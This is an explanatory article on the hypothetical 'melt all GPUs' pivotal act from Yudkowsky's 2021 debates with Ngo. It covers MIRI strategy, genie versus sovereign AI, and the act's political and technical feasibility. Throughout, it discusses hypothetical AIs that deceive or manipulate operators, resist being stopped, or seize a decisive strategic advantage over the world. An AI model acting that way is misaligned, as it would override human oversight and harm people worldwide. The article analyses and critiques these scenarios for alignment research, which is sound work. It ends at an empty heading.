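# The "melt all GPUs" example of a pivotal act

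## What a pivotal act is and why some AI researchers wanted one

"Melt all GPUs" is a hypothetical example from the debate over how humanity could survive the invention of very powerful artificial intelligence. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in writing over how hard that problem is, and Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose only job would be to build microscopic machines that melt the world's AI chips. He meant this as an illustration of a "pivotal act", not as a proposal. In this debate, the term usually means a single deed that stops everybody else from building a disastrous AI. The idea of a pivotal act is several years older than the example and comes mostly from one small organization.

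That organization is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. People still disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", a definition that Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, discussed in January 2026. The choice of definition makes little difference to the pivotal-act argument, which only requires an AI that can do science and engineering at or above the human level. Such an AI is "aligned" if it does what its operators intend without causing a catastrophe. *Principles in AI alignment*, a page on Arbital,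 an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, describes the goal as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea".

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips first designed to draw images. They do many simple calculations at once, so developers train and run most large AI models on them. Nanotechnology, in this debate, means machines of molecular size that can copy themselves and work in the open environment. Such machines do not exist yet. The Overton window is the range of policies that a person can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Yudkowsky holds that every pivotal act lies outside it.

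### Why the first AGI mattered so much

The idea rests on a hypothesis called fast local takeoff. "Fast" means that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. This might happen because an AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, and so on. "Local" means that the gain would stay with one project instead of spreading through the whole economy as it happened. The leading project could end up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor can effectively resist its holder.

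Suppose one careful project builds AGI first and manages to align it. Rivals working with similar ideas and chips will get there some months or years later, and some of them will be less careful. If one unaligned AGI is enough to destroy the world, the first project's care doesn't protect anyone from a less careful one. For a while, though, the first project has the only tool that might be strong enough to prevent later AGIs. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, therefore gives the first AGI the sole purpose of stopping the AGIs that come right behind it from destroying the world "six months later".

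The worry grows with the number of builders because each one adds another chance of catastrophe. If each new AGI project had an independent 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten of them would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. After thirty it would be about 4 percent. The 10 percent figure is made up, and independence is a strong assumption. The first project could, for instance, publish its safety methods and so lower the risk for later ones. MIRI argued that most ways of building AGI could not be made safe after the fact without delays of several years, so published methods would be of little use to a rival in a hurry that had already half built the wrong kind of system.

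The argument's proposed remedy depends more on fast local takeoff than its claim of danger does. If progress is gradual and a dozen projects stay level with each other, the least careful of them is still dangerous, but none has the lead it would need to do anything decisive about the others. Rejecting fast local takeoff therefore implies that the remedy may not be available, but it doesn't show that later AGIs are harmless.

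### MIRI's strategy in 2017 and 2018

In its earlier years MIRI had a more ambitious aim, which Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI", meaning a superhuman AI that wants what is good for humanity. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later retrospective, he usually spoke of MIRI itself, or some equivalent group, building one. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that the institute's senior staff had come to think AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected.

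MIRI (2017) outlined its strategic thinking in a fundraising appeal that December. It started from the best long-run future for all sentient beings and repeatedly asked what would most likely have had to come first. Nobody can say with confidence what that future looks like, and MIRI thought that people who rushed to lock in an answer would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a "stable period" in which to work it out. Before that can begin, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI threatens an existential catastrophe and people must make every decision under time pressure.

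MIRI expected that ending the acute risk would require a new technology, and that AGI would probably arrive before any other invention that could do the job. The most likely good outcome was therefore that a project would use its AGI to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", only enough to end that risk. Doing so would be a pivotal act, though the appeal doesn't use the phrase.

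MIRI thought such a project would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand what each part of their system was doing and why the parts were safe together. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

The appeal describes what MIRI's staff would expect to have happened if things turn out well. MIRI's own part was to research how to make early AGI designs easier to understand, not to build an AGI and act on the world with it. MIRI thought other paths were less probable but still worth some of the world's effort. The argument is thin, and MIRI more or less conceded this by saying that it had not written up much of its thinking in any detail. The most important step is the one from "end the acute risk period" to "with a new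 technology", and the appeal contains little to persuade a reader who thinks a treaty could end that period.

*2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) explained some of MIRI's motives. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it by brute force with methods they could hardly interpret, and that "haste is essential". He also wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable, on an astronomical scale, to extinction by AGI, which helps to explain why MIRI was then looking for a safe way through AGI rather than a permanent ban. In a footnote, he said the research might open a way to aligning AGI systems that "perform limited tasks", a narrower goal than aligning an AI that runs things on its own. The update did not include the fuller account of strategy that MIRI had promised in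 2017, and announced that the institute would keep most of its new research private by default.

### A limited AI instead of one that runs the world

The preference for limited tasks was already a few years old by then. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) noted that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring work on task-based AGI. His running example was an AGI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything else within its reach into pink cars.

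Bostrom calls an AI that carries out orders a "genie" and an AI that pursues long-term goals using its own judgment a "sovereign". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can stop and ask its users what they meant. Its task is limited, so after a certain amount of effort it gains nothing by doing more. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its makers also have less to specify, because telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients, though hard, is easier than telling it everything that matters to humans. On this view, building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

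The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the switch gained so much, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in the comments on that page. Christiano compared, roughly, a genie that behaves safely because it keeps consulting a human with a copy that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what the human would have said. The copy can fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too, or if a prediction is wrong. He thought wrong predictions about people would mostly be harmless, because predicting that a man will not order his own death doesn't require a subtle grasp of human values. He also thought the original genie would be at a severe disadvantage, since people would have to take part in every medium- and long-term decision.

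Yudkowsky replied that this assumed the hard part was already solved. An AI that searches for proposals its user would approve may find one that the user approves by mistake and that kills him. Much of the strategy rested on the assumption that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie. Yudkowsky was only modestly confident of this, putting the probability at more than 50 percent. He also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case building a genie instead would save perhaps one percent of the work.

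Limiting an AGI also creates problems. More power and intelligence are useful for almost any task, so an AGI has a reason to acquire them even when its task is small. Yudkowsky warned in *Limited AGI* in 2017 that designers would have to prevent this in many places. The people who give a genie orders face temptation for as long as it works, whereas a sovereign's makers face it mainly while they are building the system. Arbital calls the moral hazard for a genie's users the obvious disadvantage of the approach.

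Yudkowsky's minimality principle is a rule for choosing which task to give a limited AGI that has to prevent all other AGIs. It favors the plan that demands the least dangerous *thinking* from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer alarming actions. On this view, an AGI that looks for strategies within one field of engineering is safer than one that looks for strategies of every possible kind, including strategies for handling people. A physically drastic plan could therefore count as safer than a gentle one, if the gentle one required an AI that understands and steers human societies. This rule accounts for much of the strangeness of the examples in this literature.

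### The definition on Arbital

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act settles a win or drastically raises the probability of one. The page calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should not stretch its definition.

The temptation Yudkowsky had in mind concerns research funding. A donor who fears extinction by AI might offer grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write a paper he knows he can finish, say on self-driving trucks and unemployment. He can always link it to the donor's fear by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. But the paper is one small input among many, and the danger from AI is the same after it as before. A second case is an AI locked up so tightly that it can only confirm whether given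 theorems are provable. Mathematics helps alignment research, so the device is "relevant", but nobody has an obvious way to save the world with it. Arbital puts curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis in the same category, as achievements that would leave the alignment problem unchanged.

Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card ends the game. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and dealing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, while one that slows the dealing by 1 percent is not. A card that raises the chance of a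 red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but still not pivotal, because it doesn't change the basic nature of the game. Arbital sets no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and the analogy doesn't settle how to classify thirty one-point cards played together.

In the page's most developed example, operators order a genie to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as accurate simulations. The genie can build molecular nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in any great detail. The operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate, one day outside is about 27 years inside, and the six months in Yudkowsky's minimality principle become five thousand years. The upload alone would not save anyone, because the researchers could still fail to solve alignment. It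 counts as pivotal because they would have almost unlimited time to check their work, instead of racing everyone else at equal speed. Unlike the trucking paper, they would not have their effect diluted by a larger pool, because no other uploads would exist.

One other candidate is raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. Another is building a limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies appears as a borderline case.

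It is easy to make something perfectly safe if it doesn't have to do anything pivotal. Arbital gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The designer of a limited AI has to find a task that is pivotal but narrow enough that an AI built only for that task would be much safer than one built to do everything. This is hard because most interesting tasks seem to require general intelligence.

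### The revision of November 2021

Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters. The older text applied the word to any event that decides the long-run future or drastically changes the odds, so it listed an unaligned AI's conquest of the universe alongside the enhancement of human intelligence. This caused trouble in conversation, because researchers who asked what the easiest pivotal act might be wanted to hear about ways of saving the world. Under the written definition, the answer was probably some way of destroying it, which looks much easier.

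On November 16, 2021, the day after the conversation with the GPU example appeared online, an editor changed the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal act" now referred only to good events. Bad events were called "existential catastrophes", and the two together were called "astronomically significant events". The examples stayed mostly the same but moved to new headings. For instance, a brain scan so detailed that it quickly leads to an unaligned, brain-like AI moved from the pivotal events to the existential catastrophes.

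The narrower meaning matched how people already used the term, but it made success part of the definition. A project that tries to end the acute risk period and wrecks the world in the attempt has not performed a pivotal act under the new definition. Pivotal acts are therefore good by definition, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should *attempt* one.

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) dates the Arbital entry on pivotal acts to 2015 but remembers hearing the phrase only from 2020, and far more often after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. According to Raemon, most people who had recently started using it picked it up from context and never read the definition.

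## September 2021: the example is set out

On September 5, 2021, Yudkowsky met Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a more hopeful view of alignment, in an online chatroom to find out where they disagreed. Soares moderated, other researchers read along, and MIRI published the log that November with very little editing. Yudkowsky began by saying he thought alignment was extremely difficult. Ngo agreed that humans would struggle to align arbitrarily powerful AIs, but he expected AIs to do most of that work at some point. He asked which types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

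In the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, the GPU example is part of Yudkowsky's answer to the question of how capable an AI must be before aligning it does anyone much good. He tried to describe that level of capability by naming a task the AI would have to be able to do. Shortly before publication, he asked readers not to call any of his points his "main" argument, because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions. He preferred that they say he had "sketched a hypothetical" in September 2021.

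### From a short window to a drastic act

Yudkowsky thought that, in the best case, only a very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could choose not to make their systems dangerously powerful. He pictured AGI as a program with a dial that controlled its power. When Ngo asked what turning it up would involve, Yudkowsky answered that it meant running the program with larger bounds on its loops, "over more GPUs". He didn't explain why he had picked GPUs as the thing to melt, but it was probably because running an AGI on more of them would make it more powerful.

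Yudkowsky, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from the same month, described how the period might end. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first. If nobody stole the code at once, another group would have AGI about a year later. After two years it would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from each other. A few careful companies might all hold back, but he did not see how the world could survive once AGI had spread that far. (*AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, has a similar figure of five more dangerous actors two years after the leader.)

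So somebody has to use the window to stop the later groups. Yudkowsky thought this would take a superintelligence, because otherwise people could do it now, and he knew of no such act that humans could carry out on their own.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because people sometimes fail to do things well within their power when they can't agree to do them. One guest in the group chat raised roughly this objection, saying the problem sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He considered the problem technical given any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible. His claim that the job needs a superintelligence is therefore partly a forecast about politics.

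Granting the forecast, the first group with AGI should look for the act that is easiest to align, meaning the one that leaves the AI the fewest ways to kill everybody in the course of doing it. The act must still be strong enough to "flip the gameboard", Yudkowsky's phrase for ending the race instead of playing it out. He added that no act this strong lies inside the Overton window. He usually got around that problem, he wrote, by using an example that was strong enough but not the easiest to align: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." (By 2022 he was writing "burn all GPUs".)

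"Usually" suggests that he had said it before, but there is no known written use of the example from before September 5, 2021. Parts of the example are older. Until that November, Arbital's list of pivotal events included nanotechnology that would give an AI's operators a direct way to achieve another item on the list, such as preventing hostile superintelligences, but it did not mention chips. The group chat covers the same period and also treats nanotechnology as powerful enough to save the world, but nobody in it mentions melting anything.

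### What the task would demand

Yudkowsky said this was the wrong act to choose because the machines would have to work in the open world, which is full of complicated details, and the AI would have to handle too many of those details as its operators wished. He didn't list these details, but at a minimum the AI would have to design machines that could copy themselves outdoors and recognize GPUs, keep them from harming anything else, and get them to stop.

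Nobody has built anything like these machines, so the operators would depend on the AI for the whole design and could not check its work. In the group chat, Yudkowsky argued that humans cannot reliably judge what a DNA sequence, or a long stream of instructions to a molecular factory, will do. A guest suggested that people could instead check proofs or explanations supplied by the AI. Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write explanations that fooled its readers, so they would need some reason to trust it before reading them.

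It would help if the AI were good at this kind of engineering but worse than a human at manipulating people. Yudkowsky thought such an AI was possible in principle. Its makers would have asked it not to think much about psychology. In a second session with Ngo, on September 8, he compared it to a beaver, which builds dams without being a general engineer. He counted such an AI among the more plausible miracles one could specify in advance, but did not expect it by default.

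Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differed from predicting protein shapes, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had learned to do without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky thought a lot might depend on this. If the two problems were alike, people could perhaps build the machines with an AlphaFold 3 that was just as safe. He was confident that they differed but didn't say how. Ngo also wondered whether training could produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems is already lethal if it spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill the operators.

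The machines get their reach by copying themselves, since one machine becomes about a trillion after forty doublings. Copying also spreads mistakes, because a flaw in the original, such as in the rule for when to stop copying, will be in all trillion. The release can't be properly rehearsed, because a sealed laboratory doesn't contain the weather, wildlife and children that the machines would encounter outside. This is a physical version of Yudkowsky's general worry about training AI, that good behavior learned where mistakes are survivable may not carry over to a setting where the first mistake kills everyone.

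It isn't clear which hardware the instruction to "melt all GPUs" covers. There are GPUs in data centers, game consoles and office laptops, and most phones have a small one on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. Google trains its largest models on chips of its own design that are not GPUs. An AI that followed the instruction literally would destroy a great many phones and leave some of the most dangerous computers in the world running. The operators want to destroy something like "hardware that could run a world-destroying AGI", and which hardware that is depends on how efficient future AI programs become. The AI would have to act on the purpose of the instruction, and getting an AI to do that reliably is a large part of the alignment problem.

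The "(only)" would also be hard to satisfy, because melting chips can start fires. GPUs construct the images in hospital scanners and help steer some cars, so the AI would need a way to decide which losses its operators could accept. Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. If the machines inspected a trillion objects and mistook one in a million for a GPU (both numbers are invented), they would wrongly destroy a million objects.

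Stopping may be the hardest requirement, because the operators need the machines to resist some people and obey others. The owner of a data center and his government will both try to save the GPUs, and the act fails if they succeed. But if nobody can stop the machines, the operators can't correct a mistake. According to *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, a LessWrong thread from November 2023, either the world's governments have to support the system or it has to be very hard to stop, but once people know how to build aligned AI, they must be able to switch it off or they lose most of the value of the future.

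In his notes on the September sessions, Soares illustrated the general difficulty by comparing a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target reliably, the laser has to refocus when there is fog in the way and redirect itself when there are mirrors. An operator who shuts the AI down is another obstacle for such a plan to get past. People want a plan that gets past almost every obstacle but gives way to that one. Soares understood Yudkowsky to think that such a plan is "a very unnatural sort of object".

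A mistake in any of these parts could ruin the act, and most of the difficulty comes from releasing the machines. Designing them at least requires the AI to think only about engineering, as the minimality principle recommends. An act that needed similar engineering but no worldwide search for chips would have fewer details to get right.

### What the example was for

Yudkowsky wrote that he used "melt all GPUs" to talk about how much power a pivotal act requires and how far outside the Overton window it falls. He thought the example was about right on both.

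The point about power came up repeatedly with Ngo, who described several AIs that might be safe because of what they could not do. One only proved theorems, and another studied experimental data but lost track of its aims if it ran for more than a week or so. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits might reduce the danger somewhat, but kept asking what anyone would then do with the AI. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." An AI able to find and melt every GPU on Earth would clearly have to be powerful. Politically, the example is hard to mistake for an ordinary policy proposal, because it means destroying valuable property in every country without the owners' permission.

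That November, in a follow-up to the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, he told the alignment researcher Rohin Shah a more general reason for liking concrete examples. He complained that people speak of "an AGI that just helps humans" without ever settling what it does. When asked how powerful it is, they imagine it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. An AI that sends out megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms is harder to be vague about, because it is plainly very powerful and no human could check what all those instructions are for.

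None of this makes the example a plan. Yudkowsky wrote in the same message that "we should do some other thing instead".

### The act he did not name

He already had another act in mind, which he wrote was easier to align but also outside the Overton window. He did not say what it was. Talking about GPUs let him convey the scale of the unnamed act without having to defend it. If anyone said "How dare you?!", he could answer, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

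This should reassure anyone who feared that MIRI was trying to build GPU-melting machines, but it does much less for other worries. His stated reason for not melting the GPUs was that it needs too much alignment work. He didn't mention the owners, the law or the people who depend on the chips. He may well have cared about all of them, but his stated objection would disappear if somebody found a way to align machines in the open air. People who object to a small group forcing a change on the whole world have even less reason to be reassured, since he says in the same message that the act he prefers is about as unacceptable politically. Some readers later made this complaint.

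The secrecy is also awkward because Yudkowsky told Shah that plans tend to look safe until somebody spells them out, and that applies to the plan he calls "more alignable" but will not describe. He may have had good reasons to keep quiet, since naming the act might have provoked the same outrage or tempted somebody to try it badly. But the only reason he gave in the conversation was that he wanted to avoid that argument, and an outsider could not check whether the act really was easier to align.

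The only hint about the unnamed act came a few minutes later, when he told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it could do so by running a superintelligence only in the area of "engineering nanosystems". The act may therefore have used nanotechnology as well, with less to get right than in finding chips around the world, but this is a guess that neither of the September conversations confirms.

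### Ngo's alternative

Ngo responded to the GPU message by suggesting another pivotal act, which was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. This would not require anyone to destroy anything, and few people would find it outrageous. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that every sufficiently powerful act lies outside the Overton window. (It would have to do more than produce a solution, though, since a careless group can ignore a solution that a careful group has found.)

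Yudkowsky thought that using an AI to solve alignment demanded more dangerous abilities than using one to engineer nanosystems, which he called "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous". To solve alignment, the AI would probably have to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail". Those abilities presumably worried him because an AI that had them could build a successor and manipulate people. He argued that a group that could run such an AI safely should perform some easier pivotal act first. He was comparing alignment research with designing nanosystems, so his reply doesn't imply that melting the GPUs would be easier than alignment research.

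Ngo said his wider view depended on this point. He had assumed that solving intellectual problems was safer than acting in the world. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do a range of reasoning tasks without much sign of pursuing goals. He argued that humans seek power largely because evolution selected for it, but that evolution selected very little for scientific ability. On this view, it should be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

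Yudkowsky agreed with this "in a certain broad sense", but thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities have in common. He argued that an AI trained only to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that. He added that science requires an AI to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and humans have to judge the results. He made an exception for pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. He would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics.

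Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky changed his position much afterward. On September 25, Ngo wrote up his own case in a follow-up to the debate, starting from the observation that AIs far from general had already solved several "grand challenges" in the field. In its index of the conversations, MIRI summarizes him as expecting narrow AI to become superhuman at "many types of scientific research". That November, Yudkowsky rejected Shah's summary of Ngo's position as implausible. He wrote that asking for a weak, safe system that does world-saving work is like asking for "nonwet water", and that AI that does alignment research is an extreme case of it. Ngo also wanted to change the summary, because Shah had written "narrow AI" and Ngo meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including fairly general ones that only answer questions.

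A lot depends on how much research the AI has to do. If it must deliver a complete method for aligning a superintelligence, Yudkowsky's worry is serious, because people would have to judge something they could not have worked out themselves. If it helps with many smaller problems whose answers people can check, it may not need to understand psychology deeply, but the help may not add up to a pivotal act. Shah was more hopeful. He pointed out that safety methods only have to work up to the level of intelligence at which an AI can perform a pivotal act, and he thought there was a real chance that they would. Yudkowsky had strong intuitions that they would not, but he admitted more than once that he had not found a way to explain the theory behind those intuitions. This exchange gives an outsider little reason to be confident in Yudkowsky's ranking of the dangers.

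On September 8 Ngo mentioned two other candidates. The first was to monitor every potential AGI project so well that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave that way, and that any monitoring they would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs compelling enough to scare the key decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation and "just about the worst domain to try to align". That seems too quick, since a demonstration that an AI is dangerous could persuade people because it is sound, and they could check it without trusting the AI that suggested it.

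Ngo did not press the point. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics. On the first day he had said that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", but agreed to work within it for the time being. The two sessions therefore contain very little argument about whether governments could do the job, although Yudkowsky's case for needing a superintelligence depends on the claim that they could not.

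## Late 2021 to 2022: would it work, and who could carry it out?

Readers soon raised the political question that Ngo had not pursued. MIRI published the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), on November 15, and a commenter asked who would back the team that melted the GPUs. If no major government or coalition did, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as the chips melted, seize its AGI and force the team to use it for other goals.

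That would be worse than an ordinary failure, because the government with the nearest police or soldiers would take control of the world's only AGI. That government might care much less about safety than the team did.

### Arrest, deterrence and Singapore

Yudkowsky agreed that the act was unrealistic and repeated that it demands too much alignment work. But if a team somehow managed that work, he argued, its machines would already be able to search the whole planet, melt their targets, and avoid hurting people or vital infrastructure. He thought it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to show convincingly that they could. A government that wanted to seize the AGI would then have to consider that its own equipment might be melted.

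Deterrence only helps a team that has the machines ready before anyone tries to stop it. In April 2022, a commenter with engineering experience, writing about pivotal acts in general, pointed out that a threat fails if its targets don't believe it or can strike first. A demonstration would make the threat believable, but it would reveal that the team has AGI. A deterrent is also more dangerous to own than a GPU melter, because it has to work on whatever its operators choose, whereas Yudkowsky's instruction was to use the machines "(only)" on GPUs.

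He did not see a realistic way for a team to get that far in anything like the current world, "even assuming away the alignment problem". He doubted that the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act, though he expected them to tolerate people increasing an AI's power until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing it on purpose. The closest he came to suggesting a route was imagining Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a sealed-off team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

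The commenter doubted that Singapore would be enough, because many major governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure over the destruction of so much valuable property. The reply was that Singapore looks less attractive to threaten if its ally can "find and melt arbitrary objects". The pact would therefore make the local police friendly, but protection from every other country would still depend on the machines.

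Yudkowsky thought the political problem looked "a lot less impossible" than alignment, but admitted he didn't know how to solve it. The commenter worried that researchers might get their miracle on alignment and still lose because nobody had worked on the easier political problem. The commenter had not realized until then that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a large political component, and suggested saying so on Arbital. The criticism is fair, because MIRI's 2017 appeal had described the job as a small set of science and engineering tasks, and a reader could easily have concluded that the political problem would need no work.

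The argument started again in 2022 in response to *AGI Ruin*. A commenter predicted that people would see the act as extreme terrorism, jail the team and rebuild the GPUs, and that anything to do with AI safety would become taboo. A defender of the example imagined that Iceland had melted the GPUs. It would then have to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project and be able to destroy any new GPUs people built. The defender thought nanotechnology would offer many ways to protect a team and, as an extreme case, suggested moving the team and its AGI to the Moon first. The defender also found it plausible that the whole world would "roll over" for ten years or so when faced with such overwhelming force, but preferred a plan that didn't rely on this.

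The commenter then asked how an AI could protect its makers from commandos without understanding people. This is a good question because the minimality principle favors an AGI that thinks only about engineering. The defender again relied on distance, arguing that a team on the Moon or deep in the Earth's crust could manage for a very long time without an AI that models humans. But the task now included a rocket and a Moon base with ten years of supplies. The commenter was partly persuaded but complained that "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of such a plan.

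### Could states do it together?

A team would not need to hide on the Moon if the most powerful governments wanted the same thing. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how likely that was in another conversation, published in February 2022. Carl Shulman, who also researches risks from AI, contributed to the discussion.

Ngo thought that tracking and limiting computing power was a promising way to influence AGI development. He expected better options to appear as people learned more about how AI develops, and compared this to nuclear arms control, which nobody could have planned well before knowing the details of uranium enrichment. Yudkowsky replied that countries had known specific things about biological weapons and written specific treaties, which failed. Shulman explained that the great powers hadn't cared much about those weapons and had signed a treaty with no provisions for checking compliance,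 while the nuclear and chemical agreements had such provisions and worked. He said the AI equivalent of the bioweapons treaty would be a nice unenforced statement of safety principles, after which everyone builds AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

Shulman's history supports a less bleak conclusion than the one Yudkowsky drew from it, since it suggests that governments can enforce a ban when they care about it. Ngo made a similar point by imagining somebody with Yudkowsky's outlook in the 1930s, who predicts that thirty years after the first atomic bomb, people will be able to build one in their back yards and governments will be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo didn't think he could have found a convincing counterargument then.

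Yudkowsky granted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he thought this depended on facts that don't hold for AGI. Not every country can mine uranium, and centrifuges stayed hard to build outside the developed world. Nuclear weapons also don't "produce streams of gold" that grow as their owners turn up the power and then ignite the atmosphere at some unpredictable level. Ngo objected that nuclear energy is a stream of gold in many ways. Yudkowsky compared nuclear plants to narrow AI, because a country gets richer by building more of them, but no single plant has a dial that produces more and more wealth as it is turned up and then destroys the world.

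Yudkowsky did concede that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for seven years under some conditions. He assumed that AGI was like nuclear weapons, in that turning it up was not tempting and everyone knew where the danger began. He also assumed that governments controlled all the chips for training neural networks and that there were no more public GPU farms. He chose seven years because Ngo had cited an OpenAI estimate that software improvements had cut hardware requirements by a factor of 44 over such a period. After seven years, he worried that a new approach to AI as important as deep learning would force the great powers to "lock down on individual GPUs".

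So he could already picture governments holding AGI back for some years without nanotechnology, though only for a kind of AGI he didn't expect. Soares thought one of the two main disagreements in the conversation was how easily politics, or AI systems too weak to be frightening, could end the acute risk period. Ngo said that developing concrete governance plans was "in some sense" his full-time job and that he still felt well behind. Detailed proposals for a government-enforced halt came later.

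### If the chips melt only once

"Melt all GPUs" sounds like a single event, and several commenters thought a single event would not be pivotal because people would build more GPUs. One called it "a stalling tactic, not a winning strategy".

A rough, illustrative calculation shows how short the stall could be. Suppose the computing power of the AI chips sold each year has always grown exponentially at a rate k, and sales are running at f per year when the chips melt. The lost stock, which is the sum of all past sales, is then f/k. If the factories survive and sales keep growing at the same rate, buyers will acquire new computing power of f(e^(kT) − 1)/k in time T. This equals the lost stock when e^(kT) = 2, so the world replaces everything it lost in the time it takes the rate of sales to double, regardless of the size of the stock.

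In October 2026, *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, put the doubling time at nine months, or growth of about 2.5 times a year. On these assumptions, the lost stock would be replaced in about nine months, and the gap between this world and one in which nobody had melted any GPUs would keep shrinking.

| Months after the melting | New stock compared with what melted | New stock compared with a world where nothing melted |
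|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 times | 50% |
| 18 | 3 times | 75% |
| 27 | 7 times | 88% |
| 36 | 15 times | 94% |

After 27 months, the world that lost its chips would be less than two months behind.

The assumption of steady past growth is wrong, but it has little effect on the replacement time. Epoch AI estimates that growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year, so older chips make up less of the stock than the assumption implies. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled and that new installations were 2.7 times those of the year before. Those figures give a replacement time of about eight months. Accounting for chips that wear out would shorten it slightly further.

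The assumption that production carries on as before matters much more. If sales stopped growing and held steady, replacing the stock would take 1/k, or about 13 months. At half the old output, it would take a little over two years. Chip factories and design offices run on computers, some of which contain GPUs, so production might also stop for a while, which would add to the delay. Buyers might hesitate to spend billions on hardware that had just melted, or they might pay any price to be first again. A delay of one to three years seems more realistic than nine months, but it would not end the race.

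Participants in the 2021 discussion disagreed about whether a delay would be enough. One suggested destroying every chip factory instead of melting GPUs. Another answered that this would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old hardware sufficient for AGI. The first replied that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. That argument is reasonable for a ten-year delay, but nine extra months would add less than 40 percent to a two-year deadline, and the team best placed to use them might be in prison.

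### If nobody may build new ones

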